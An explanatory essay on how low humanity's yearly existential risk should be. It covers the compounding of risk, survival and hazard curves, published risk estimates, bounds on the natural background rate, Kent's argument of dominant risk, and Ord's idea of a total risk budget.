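# How low should humanity's yearly existential risk be, and how should risk levels be compared across time?

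## The question, and the arithmetic of risk over time

Existential risk is the probability that humanity will go extinct or otherwise permanently lose most of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Much of the writing since then is about how large the risk is now and how to reduce it. A separate question is how low the risk would have to be for a civilisation to reasonably live with it. Answering that requires comparing levels of risk over very different lengths of time.

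The comparison is harder than it looks because small yearly risks build up. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 6. The figure appears in the headline of an AlterNet interview with him, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). If the risk is the same every year, it comes to about 0.18% a year. Suppose a future civilisation reduces its yearly risk to 0.1%. Its people would be safer in any given year than people today, but they would have only an even chance of surviving the next 693 years and about a 0.005% chance (1 in 22,000) of lasting 10,000 years, roughly as long as humans have farmed.

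### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event, and existential risk is the probability of that event over a stated period. Writers often confuse the two. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an article for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of a pandemic model in which each pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that only one pandemic in ten thousand carries any danger of extinction. This is implausible because any global pandemic carries at least a little. The modellers presumably meant that one in ten thousand would cause extinction.

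Extinction is the clearest kind of existential catastrophe, but it only counts as one if it comes early. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and that extinction then would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. Even early extinction need not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* gives way to descendants or successors who are just as intelligent and sentient.

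Other existential catastrophes leave people alive. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world, and climate change that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Bostrom's later definition includes such cases because it covers either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

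An existential catastrophe can also happen long before extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a regime that takes over the world, prevents all rebellion through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and nobody survives. They want to date the existential catastrophe to the takeover, because after that something was bound to kill everyone eventually. Ord applies the same rule to his own estimates. For slow processes such as climate change, he estimates the chance that the point of no return comes within 100 years, even if the worst effects come later, so his 1 in 6 is not the chance that everyone will be dead in a century.

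Published figures are easy to misread on this point. The page for an interview with Ord, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, gives the same 1 in 6 as the chance of humanity's future "being extinguished this century", which a quick reader could take to mean extinction alone. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, deliberately covers only the simpler question of what could kill everyone and how likely it is. An extinction estimate lower than Ord's number may be consistent with it, because his number also includes other existential catastrophes.

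It is also unclear how much of the future's expected value must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential. (Expected value here is the average value of the ways the future might turn out, weighted by their probability.) Greaves suggests that "a large fraction" might mean 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define an existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, but their definition oddly allows humanity to suffer more than one, which complicates calculations. The first could happen when a regime takes over and leaves only a slight hope of escape, and the second when that hope disappears. Humanity could even suffer an existential catastrophe and then recover.

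This may well be a good way to think about value, but the usual arithmetic assumes that an existential catastrophe can happen only once. A stricter definition works better for that arithmetic, where an existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Humanity "survives" until a given date if it avoids any such catastrophe up to that date. In this sense, humanity does not survive if it falls under a permanent world dictatorship, even though people are still alive.

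On any of these definitions, a limit on existential risk would leave much about the future open. A civilisation could meet a strict limit on catastrophe and still achieve rather little. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many actions can substantially change the long-term future without changing existential risk, and that focusing solely on that risk would make sense only if likely futures fell into two sharply separate classes of value.

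### Two kinds of standard

Under a comparative standard, a risk is acceptable if it is lower than some existing level, such as today's risk or the natural background rate, which is the yearly probability that natural causes alone would drive humans extinct. An absolute standard sets a fixed limit regardless of the current risk.

On Ord's estimate, the civilisation at 0.1% a year is safer than ours. Its yearly risk is a little over half of today's, and its chance of catastrophe is 9.5% per century, compared with 16.7% for the present century. But it fails an absolute standard, chosen only for illustration, on which humanity should have at least a 90% chance of lasting another million years. Meeting that standard would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 10 million a year, and the civilisation's risk is roughly 9,500 times that limit.

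Both verdicts are arithmetically correct. The comparison is between two yearly rates, so its result doesn't depend on how long the civilisation hopes to last. The absolute limit in the example comes from a target for survival over a particular span, so a longer span makes it stricter. Someone could also set an absolute limit directly on the yearly rate, say 1 in a million. Risk at that level every year would give humanity about a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

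### Converting between periods

To survive two periods humanity has to survive the first and then survive the second, so the chances multiply. If the risk in each period is r, on condition that humanity has reached that period, then the chance of surviving N periods is (1 − r)^N. Total risk, the probability that a catastrophe happens at least once, is what remains:

total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

A constant risk of 0.1% a year compounds to a 9.5% chance of existential catastrophe over a century, 63% over 1,000 years and 99.995% over 10,000 years. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years would give 100% after 1,000 years and an impossible 1,000% after 10,000. Multiplication is a good approximation while the total stays below a few per cent, but becomes less accurate as the total grows.

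Inverting the same formula converts a century's risk into a yearly one. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the century gives a yearly risk of 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or 0.182%. Dividing 1 in 6 by 100 gives 0.167%, which is slightly too low because humanity faces the later years' risk only if it survives the earlier ones. The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is not part of Ord's view. He also does not expect every later century to be as dangerous as this one, since he gives humanity about an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, and that could not be right if a 1 in 6 risk recurred every century indefinitely.

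When r is small and constant, (1 − r)^T is very close to e^(−rT), where T is the number of years and e is about 2.718. Most of the other useful conversions follow from this approximation.

- **Expected survival** is about 1/r years, so 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1% a year.
- **Half-life**, the time after which the chance of having survived is one half, is ln 2 / r. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, hence the 693 years.
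- **The yearly rate needed** to survive T years with probability q is −ln q / T. It comes from setting e^(−rT) equal to q and solving for r.

The expected survival time is longer than the half-life because a minority of possible histories last very long and pull the average up. Only about 37% of all possible histories outlast the average.

For a survival chance q of 90%, −ln q is about 0.105, so the yearly rate has to be about 1 in 9.5 million over a million years, or 1 in 9.5 billion over a billion years. The choice of span usually matters more than the choice of probability. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 99% over the same span requires a rate about 69 times lower, while keeping the same chance over a billion years instead of a thousand requires a rate a million times lower.

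| Yearly risk | Risk over a century | Half-life | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.182% (1 in 6 a century) | 16.7% | 380 years | 1 in 83 million | about 10^−792 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 years | 1 in 22,000 | about 10^−435 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 6,900 years | 37% | about 10^−43 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 6.9 million years | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.000001% | 6.9 billion years | 99.9999% | 99.99% |

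The third row corresponds to a real model of the "time of perils", the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous era and, if it survives, will be far safer from then on. The model sets the later risk at 1 in 10,000 per period. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, if the period is a year, the chance of surviving a further million years is about 10^−43. At that level of risk, a civilisation still has a 99% chance of surviving any given century.

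A change in risk can look tiny or enormous depending on which of these quantities a writer reports. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad discusses Bostrom's scenario in which humanity could live on Earth for a billion years, or 10 million centuries, and an action cuts existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Thorstad replies that this has to be a cut in total risk over the whole billion years, so the chance of surviving that long must be at least 1 in 100 million. Assuming the risk is the same in every century, he calculates that it must be as low as about 1.6 in a million per century. (The formula gives slightly more, about 1.8 in a million.) Either figure is around 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for the present century. Thorstad thinks writers should report risk per century, partly because people can predictably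 affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few nearby ones, but hardly at all in distant ones.

### Hazard and survival curves

Real risks change over time, so the formulas need generalising. The tools come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long people, machines or species last. Anders Sandberg tried them out on humanity in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short internal paper for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. A colleague had suggested drawing up a mortality table for the species. Sandberg concluded that nobody knows enough to make a sensible one, but the shapes of the survivorship curves were still useful.

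A survival curve, S(t), plots the probability that humanity has avoided catastrophe up to time t. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard function, λ(t), is the rate at which catastrophe occurs at time t, given that it has not already occurred. It equals −S′(t)/S(t), which is the speed at which the curve is falling divided by its current height. The survival curve can be recovered from the hazard as S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard accumulated by time t. With a constant hazard r, this is e^(−rt) again.

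*Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) notes that a hazard is strictly a rate, not a probability. A hazard of 0.1 per century means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe in that century. Unlike a probability, a hazard can exceed 1, and a hazard of 2 per century means an 86% chance. For yearly figures as small as the ones discussed here, the difference is negligible, so one number can serve for both.

The condition "given that it has not struck already" makes a large difference. For people alive in year 10,000, the chance that the civilisation at 0.1% a year ends that year is 0.1%, the same yearly risk that everyone before them faced. Seen from the start, the chance that it ends in that year is about 1 in 22 million, because humanity has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of reaching year 10,000. Sandberg calls this second quantity the event density. It falls over time because humanity is less and less likely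 to have survived that long, even if the hazard does not fall. A very low probability of catastrophe in some distant year may therefore mean only that humanity will probably be gone by then.

Confusing unconditional with conditional risk can also hide a risk that is rising. Suppose a forecaster is sure that catastrophe will come within six centuries and thinks each century is equally likely. At the start, the chance that catastrophe comes in any given century is 1 in 6. People who reach the second century have five possible centuries left, so they face a risk of 1 in 5. The risk rises to 1 in 4, 1 in 3 and 1 in 2 in the next three centuries, and anyone who reaches the sixth faces certain catastrophe. The yearly risk that matters to the people living with it is the conditional one, which is the chance of catastrophe given that they have survived so far.

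With a constant hazard, a civilisation's chance of lasting another 1,000 years doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), a machine-learning paper that uses the same mathematics, gives the standard result that only a constant hazard has this property. At 0.1% a year, a civilisation can expect to last another 1,000 years on average, whether it is new or already 5,000 years old. Each generation would find the same 9.5% risk over its own century, but the chance of getting from the start to the fiftieth century is under 1%.

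Sandberg's simplest model shows how a constant hazard might arise. Disasters of varying size strike at some average rate, a fraction of them kill everyone, and the population recovers after each of the others. The hazard is the rate multiplied by the fraction. If a great disaster strikes once a century on average and has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving no survivors, the hazard is 0.1% a year. Slow recovery leaves humanity more vulnerable in the meantime, which over long periods raises the hazard somewhat but produces the same kind of curve. Sandberg warns that the curve can mislead if disasters tend to cluster, because it shows only an average over possible histories.

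The half-life is the time at which a survival curve crosses 50%, and the expected survival time is the area under the curve. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant hazard gives a straight downward-sloping line, and a lower hazard gives a gentler slope. Such a graph shows why the timing of a reduction matters. If a civilisation starts with a risk of 0.2% a year and halves it after 100 years, its chance of reaching year 1,000 is 33%. If it waits 500 years to make the same cut, the chance is 22%, and it would have to cut the rate to 0.02% instead of 0.1% to get back to 33%.

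These slopes represent state risk, which builds up for as long as humanity remains in a given condition. A transition risk, which comes from making a change such as introducing a technology, appears as a vertical drop. A single 5% risk multiplies every later point on the curve by 0.95. If it doesn't change the later hazard, when it occurs doesn't affect humanity's chance of surviving into the far future.

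Sandberg finds that a constant hazard describes other species tolerably well. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that extinction rates within families of organisms stay roughly constant, however old the species. Later work on fossil foraminifera, a group of single-celled sea creatures, found a mild increase with age, from about 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 at 40 million. Sandberg thinks new and dangerous technologies have probably raised the hazard for humanity. If the hazard instead falls fast enough over time, the total accumulated hazard stays finite, and the probability of survival levels off above zero instead of approaching zero.

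The choice among these shapes can matter more than any single rate. Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years using several models of the hazard, each fitted to the same natural background rate and the same expert forecasts of extinction by 2100. The central estimates ran from about 1% to about 49%. Almost all of that spread came from the assumed structure of the hazard, and the spread was wider than the uncertainty within any one model. The running example, a constant 0.1% a year, gives 63% over the same period, which is higher than any of those central estimates. Its half-life of 693 years holds only if the civilisation never lowers its yearly risk.

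## Judging a future by today's risk or by nature's

A comparative standard requires an existing level of risk to compare with, most obviously today's. Nobody can measure today's risk, because no one has ever seen an advanced civilisation fail. Researchers have to rely on judgement, and their estimates differ widely.

### Estimates of today's risk

Ord's 1 in 6 is probably the best-known figure. It rests on separate estimates for each danger over the next 100 years, which Aird (2020) includes in a database of existential risk estimates. The largest is 1 in 10 for "unaligned" artificial intelligence (AI), roughly AI that pursues goals at odds with human values. Engineered pandemics are next at 1 in 30. Nuclear war and climate change are at 1 in 1,000 each, supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000, and asteroids and comets at 1 in a million. By these estimates, almost all of the risk comes from human activity.

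Ord warned that each estimate could easily be 3 times too high or too low. Aird replied in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that even this sounded surprisingly precise for such a subject. If the total risk is uncertain by the same factor, it could be from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2 per century, or about 0.06% to 0.7% a year. A future civilisation with a risk of 0.1% a year would be safer than today's if today's risk is at the top of that range, but more dangerous if it is at the bottom.

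The next large effort was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but four months of argument barely narrowed the gap, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

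Newer figures haven't settled the matter. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on the forecasting site Metaculus was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Other recent surveys can't be converted into a yearly existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers' median probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, while the audience's mean was about 50%. Neither group's question had a deadline, and the yearly risk implied by 5% depends heavily on whether it covers fifty years or five thousand. In mid-2026, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* thought a major harm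 event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050, but such an event could fall far short of extinction.

An estimate with a deadline converts to a yearly rate if we assume the risk stays constant until then. The table also includes two older figures from Aird's database and, at the low end, a guess by a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *the discount rate is not zero*.

| Estimate | As stated | Yearly risk | A future at 0.1% a year would be |
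|---|---|---|---|
| Willard Wells, 2009 | 0.3–0.4% a year | about 0.35% | safer |
| Global catastrophic risk conference, 2008 (median) | 19% by 2100 | 0.23% | safer |
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 in 100 years | 0.18% | safer |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (median) | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% | a little more dangerous |
| Metaculus, March 2026 (mean) | 5% by 2100 | 0.07% | more dangerous |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 1% by 2100 | 0.013% | 8 times as dangerous |
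| Forum commenter | 1 in 10 million in 10 years | 0.000001% | 100,000 times as dangerous |

Ord's figure covers more than extinction, which explains some of the spread. This difference can't explain all of the spread, because the 2008 conference's estimate covered only extinction and was still higher than Ord's. Even without the commenter's guess, the highest rate is about 27 times the lowest.

Estimates for single dangers differ even more. Aird's database includes James Fodor's response to Ord, which put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over a century, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. Fodor's estimate for engineered pandemics was 0.0002%, more than 15,000 times lower than Ord's, though Fodor was estimating only extinction and asked readers not to take the numbers very seriously.

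"Today" is also vague about time. In the figures Hadshar presents, the superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. If one person had made all three forecasts, they would imply a risk of about 1 in 80,000 a year up to 2030 and about 1 in 7,000 a year for the rest of the century. A future with a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year would then be about four times as dangerous as the years up to 2030, but safer than the rest of the century.

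### What a comparison with today can show

Comparing risks across time can give us reason to think that a danger is growing or shrinking, even if we don't know how large it is. Ord revisited his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after *The Precipice* came out. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer heading for the worst path scientists had considered. He thought nuclear risk had risen, citing the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the likely end of the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. Readers can agree with those judgements even if they think his original numbers were ten times too high.

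Ord also separates changes in a risk from changes in what people know about it. Lower emissions made the world safer. Climate scientists also narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which lowered the estimated probability of extreme warming without any change in the climate itself. A fair comparison across time therefore has to re-estimate past risk with present knowledge. Otherwise, a generation might mistake a corrected estimate for a real reduction in risk.

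Knowing whether risk is rising or falling doesn't tell us whether it is low enough. Suppose Ord is right that existential risk this century is about 1 in 6, and each later century is 1% less dangerous than the one before. Despite this steady improvement, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 1 in 37 million. If a risk of 1 in 6 per century is intolerable, a slightly lower one is probably intolerable too.

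A comparative standard can also be too strict. If the forum commenter is right and today's risk is 1 in 100 million a year, a future civilisation with a yearly risk of 1 in 50 million would fail the standard, even though it would have a 98% chance of lasting a million years. The standard also loosens whenever today's risk rises. A new nuclear arms race would make it easier for a future civilisation to count as "safer than today" without reducing that civilisation's own risk.

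### The natural background rate

Natural risk is a baseline that doesn't depend on current politics. *Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, eruptions and diseases for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to work out how high the natural risk could plausibly be.

They assume a constant yearly rate, μ, so the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million, and it is hard to believe that humanity was that lucky. To turn this into a bound, they choose a level of luck, L, beyond which they will no longer believe a rate, and solve for μ:

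μ = −ln L / t

Humanity has survived for 200,000 years. If we rule out any yearly risk of natural extinction that would have given it less than a 1 in 10 chance of lasting that long, the risk is at most 1 in 87,000 a year. If we rule out only risks that would have made that chance less than 1 in a million, the bound rises to about 1 in 14,000. Longer records of survival give lower bounds.

| Record of survival | Years | Bound at L = 1 in 10 | Bound at L = 1 in a million |
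|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Since the split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Since the origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the yearly natural risk as almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000 and likely to be below 1 in 87,000. The second bound is the rate at which a species would have had only a 10% chance of surviving as long as humans have. This doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the true rate is lower. Giving a probability for the rate itself would also require a view on which rates were plausible before looking at the record.

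Survivorship bias is an obvious worry. Only a species that has survived can study its own past, so perhaps every such species finds a long record of survival, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling the step at which early humans became able to make scientific observations. In their simplest model, the step happens by chance at a constant rate, and the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of 2, however low that rate is.

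Suppose natural disasters would typically wipe out a species within 1,000 years, while the ability to do science takes a million years on average to appear. Nearly every such species would die before it could do any science. The few that managed it would have done so unusually early, typically after about 1,000 years, so their pasts would be short. A past as long as humanity's is therefore still evidence of a low rate of natural extinction.

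This reasoning fails if science could not have appeared much sooner than it did. If science always takes at least 195,000 years to appear, for example, any species that can ask the question will have survived at least that long, and we can learn almost nothing about the rate from a 200,000-year record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed minimum implausible because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

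Other evidence fits the bounds fairly well. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may come as often as every 17,000 years, but humans survived the worst of the past 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago. The lowest bound, 1 in 870,000 a year for *Homo*, is less secure. One estimate of the typical extinction rate for mammals is somewhat higher, at 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. The *Homo* bound is also based on the survival of a whole genus rather than a single species, and several human species died out during that time.

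### Why the ancient record may not apply

In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum (2022) argues that this record provides little information about modern civilisation. Asteroids may be no more common than they used to be, but they would hit a very different population. Baum divides risk into the hazard itself, the people exposed to it and their vulnerability. People can change all three, for instance by deflecting an asteroid, building refuges or making the world economy more fragile. Unless a disaster is violent enough to kill everyone outright, its final toll depends heavily on what people do.

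His second objection is that the record concerns only extinction. Civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, so most of human history contains no evidence about how easily it collapses or whether it would recover. To show how little a short record can establish, Baum uses a rule of thumb for events that have never happened: after n periods without one, the probability per period is 1/(3n). For 200,000 years without extinction, this gives about 1 in 600,000 a year. For 10,000 years of civilisation it would give 1 in 30,000, and even that assumes that the collapse of Bronze Age cities is relevant to a world with power grids and container ships.

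Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this. They restrict their bounds to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, and they give examples of natural events that modern conditions could make worse, such as an asteroid impact that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack. They also point out that the bounds are still somewhat informative. For natural disease to carry an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions would have to have raised the risk to at least 14 times their highest bound and 870 times their lowest. Most of that risk would then effectively be human-made.

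Baum's objection is stronger for existential catastrophe as a whole, because that includes a collapse with no recovery. How much stronger depends on how likely survivors are to recover. Baum notes that Bostrom and Ord expect survivors to recover fully in most cases, while his own earlier work with colleagues was less optimistic. If recovery is very likely, the extinction bound is a reasonable guide to the natural rate of existential catastrophe. Otherwise, nobody knows that rate to within a factor of ten.

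For extinction alone, though, estimates of natural risk agree much more closely than estimates of today's risk. Ord's figures for volcanoes, asteroids and comets add up to about 1 in a million a year. The superforecasters' median for all non-human causes, 0.0043% by 2100, comes to about 1 in 1.8 million a year. Both are consistent with the bound of 1 in 870,000, but they are hardly independent of it, since Ord co-wrote the paper and the forecasters could have read it.

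This makes the natural rate a steadier and much stricter standard than today's risk. The civilisation at 0.1% a year has a risk 870 times the *Homo* bound. On Ord's estimate, today's risk is even further above that bound.

But a civilisation that hoped to last as long as the Earth stays habitable, which Baum puts at roughly another billion years, would need a yearly risk far below nature's. At 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 600,000 years, a 32% chance of lasting a million, and a chance of about 10^−499 of lasting a billion. The true natural rate may be well below that bound, but even at 1 in 100 million a year, the chance of lasting a billion years would be only about 1 in 22,000. Over the next few centuries, though, natural causes are unlikely to wipe out humanity.

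### The argument of dominant risk

People also use natural risk to defend particular activities. Around 2000, physicists debated whether a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States could produce a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would consume the Earth. Most found the theoretical case against this possibility convincing, but some also wanted to know how small the remaining chance had to be to be acceptable.

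Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes one answer, which he calls the argument of dominant risk. In its simplest form, the argument is that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks humanity already faces. A stricter form compares the new risk only with natural risks that people cannot currently avoid. Either form can be made stricter by requiring the new risk to be *very* small by comparison.

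The "asteroid test" applies the stricter form to a danger scientists can estimate reasonably well. An asteroid 10 km across strikes the Earth about once in 100 million years. Kent allows up to another factor of ten because humans might survive the impact, so the yearly risk of extinction is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. An artificial risk passes if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. Several people involved in policy at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed versions of this test as a possible justification for the collider.

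Small changes in the inputs can decide the result. One group of physicists argued from the observed rate of supernovae that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over its ten-year run, or 2 in a billion a year. That would pass if the asteroid risk is 1 in 100 million and narrowly fail if it is 1 in a billion. (The physicists' figure was an upper bound. As Kent stresses, the true risk could well have been zero.)

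Kent mainly objects that one risk doesn't justify another. A distressingly high existing danger is a poor reason to add one that people could easily avoid. Everyone alive today will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unconsenting people a year would get little sympathy for arguing that those deaths were negligible by comparison. He also denies that the asteroid risk is unavoidable, since researchers were already studying ways to counter it. People may tolerate a natural danger only because they haven't yet found a way to remove it.

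The industry comparison is somewhat unfair to the asteroid test. With the world population of 6 billion that Kent uses, a risk of 1 in a billion a year averages 6 deaths a year, far fewer than 10,000. A defender could also say that the test is for setting priorities, and that a laboratory's time may be better spent on other dangers when those are a thousand times larger. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it doesn't show that the smaller risk is harmless or that anyone is entitled to impose it.

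Another reply is that an activity can only take away the future humanity would otherwise have had, and a high background risk makes that future shorter. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues on similar grounds that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose an activity has a 1 in a billion chance of ending humanity in the year it runs. If Ord's present rate lasted forever, humanity could expect about 550 more years, and the activity would shorten that by an average of 17 seconds. If humanity faced only a natural risk of 1 in a million a year, the average loss would be about 9 hours. If a billion-year future were otherwise assured, it would be a year.

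A dominant risk does make an additional one less harmful to the long-term future, but only if the dominant risk persists. If humanity later reduces it, a small risk taken today will have endangered a much longer future. The reply also leaves out the people alive when the risk is taken, who could all be killed by it whatever the background rate. It also implies, awkwardly, that a more reckless civilisation has less reason to be careful about new risks.

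Another weakness of the asteroid test is that it is applied to one activity at a time. A thousand activities could each pass at just under 1 in a billion a year and together produce a risk of nearly 1 in a million a year, about as much as Ord attributes to volcanoes and asteroids. In the argument's simplest form, which compares a new activity's risk with the total risk humanity already faces, a single activity could almost double that total and still be acceptable. The next activity would then be compared with the higher total.

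Kent reports that many thoughtful people find some version of the argument reasonable and that many others find it irrational. He doesn't claim to have refuted it, and he thinks it deserves a fuller discussion than he gives it. He concludes that nobody should use it to justify a risk of catastrophe unless it becomes clear that there is a consensus behind it.

### More people, more actors and higher stakes

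Two civilisations can have the same yearly risk but different amounts to lose. Kent multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. For the collider, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people comes to 120 expected deaths. *New Scientist* reported that Alvaro de Rujula, the leader of CERN's safety panel, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent replies that risk analysts usually treat a gamble as at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average, and he derives much stricter limits from that principle.

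If expected deaths are the right measure, a civilisation with ten times as many people needs one-tenth the yearly risk to be equally safe. But at the same yearly risk, people in both civilisations have the same chance of dying in a catastrophe, so someone who cares about fairness between individuals might see no reason to adjust for population. The two measures can give different answers about which of two civilisations is safer. On Ord's estimate, a world of 6 billion people has a risk of 0.18% a year, or about 11 million expected deaths a year if every catastrophe kills everyone. A future world of 60 billion people with a yearly risk of 0.1% would be safer for each person but would have 60 million expected deaths a year.

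A larger population may also contain more people who could cause a catastrophe. A commenter on *the discount rate is not zero* gives the example of laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment for dangerous pathogens. If the risk per century is acceptable with 10 of these laboratories, it might be too high with 100. Suppose each has an independent chance of 1 in 10 million a year of starting a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 1 in a million a year with 10 laboratories and about 1 in 100,000 with 100. Each of the 100 laboratories would have to become ten times safer to bring the total back to 1 in a million.

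The number of possible conflicts can grow faster than the number of rivals. The same commenter compares one pair of nuclear powers with a 20-way cold war. Twenty powers form 190 pairs, so if every pair were as hostile as the original two, each relationship would have to be 190 times safer to keep the total risk the same. Real rivalries wouldn't divide so neatly into pairs, because alliances would remove some conflicts and could draw bystanders into others.

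The number of actors can rise even if the population does not. *The discount rate is not zero* argues that existing threats linger while dangerous technology becomes steadily easier to acquire. Ord makes a similar point about language models that help people engineer pathogens. Very few people want to start a catastrophic pandemic, but an attempt becomes more likely as more people gain the ability to start one. The number of defenders may also rise. Another commenter expects cheap detection and sterilisation to protect a rich civilisation against biological threats, and large numbers of trustworthy AI systems to help enforce treaties. A count of laboratories or nuclear powers is therefore only a starting point for estimating total risk.

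A proper estimate of total risk already includes the number of actors, so there is no need to adjust for it again. That number matters for deciding how safe each actor has to be. If a future civilisation has 100 laboratories, each five times safer than one of today's 10, it still faces twice today's total risk.

The stakes could also grow because lives get better. Ord suggests in *The Precipice* that the value of each century has risen over the long run, as the population has grown greatly and people have come to live longer, richer lives. On that view, the same probability of catastrophe puts more value at risk over time. *The discount rate is not zero* objects that every life has equal worth, whatever a person's health, wealth or lifespan. Someone who accepts this could still want risk to be lower when there are more people, but not merely because people are better off.

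## Limiting total risk over the whole future

Comparing a civilisation's yearly risk with today's risk or with natural risk ignores how many years the civilisation will face it. Ord's standard in *The Precipice* accounts for this. He wants humanity to reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", and he measures progress towards it by total risk, the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens.

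Ord treats total risk as a fixed budget for humanity's whole future, so any risk taken in one century leaves less for later ones. A yearly risk is acceptable if it and the risks in all other years add up to no more than the budget. The same yearly risk could therefore be acceptable if it lasted fifty years but not if it lasted fifty thousand.

### Ord's two cases

Suppose humanity reduces existential risk to 1% a century and keeps it there. Ord calls this an excellent start, but humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. That is 5% of the 2,000 centuries *Homo sapiens* has already survived.

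Now suppose the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 0.904598

So humanity has about a 90.46% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The risks add up to exactly 10% (the first risk, 1%, divided by the rate of decline, one tenth). Total risk is slightly lower, at 9.54%, because humanity faces the later risks only if it survives the earlier ones. Adding the risks is therefore a safe way to estimate total risk, since risks that add up to 10% can never produce a total above 10%.

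In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asks how anything from computer data to a civilisation could last for ever, and offers a useful measure called "years at risk". This is how long the starting level of risk would have to continue to produce as much total risk as the entire future. In Ord's second case, where risk falls over time, it is about a thousand years, so the whole endless future is about as dangerous as a thousand years at a steady 1%.

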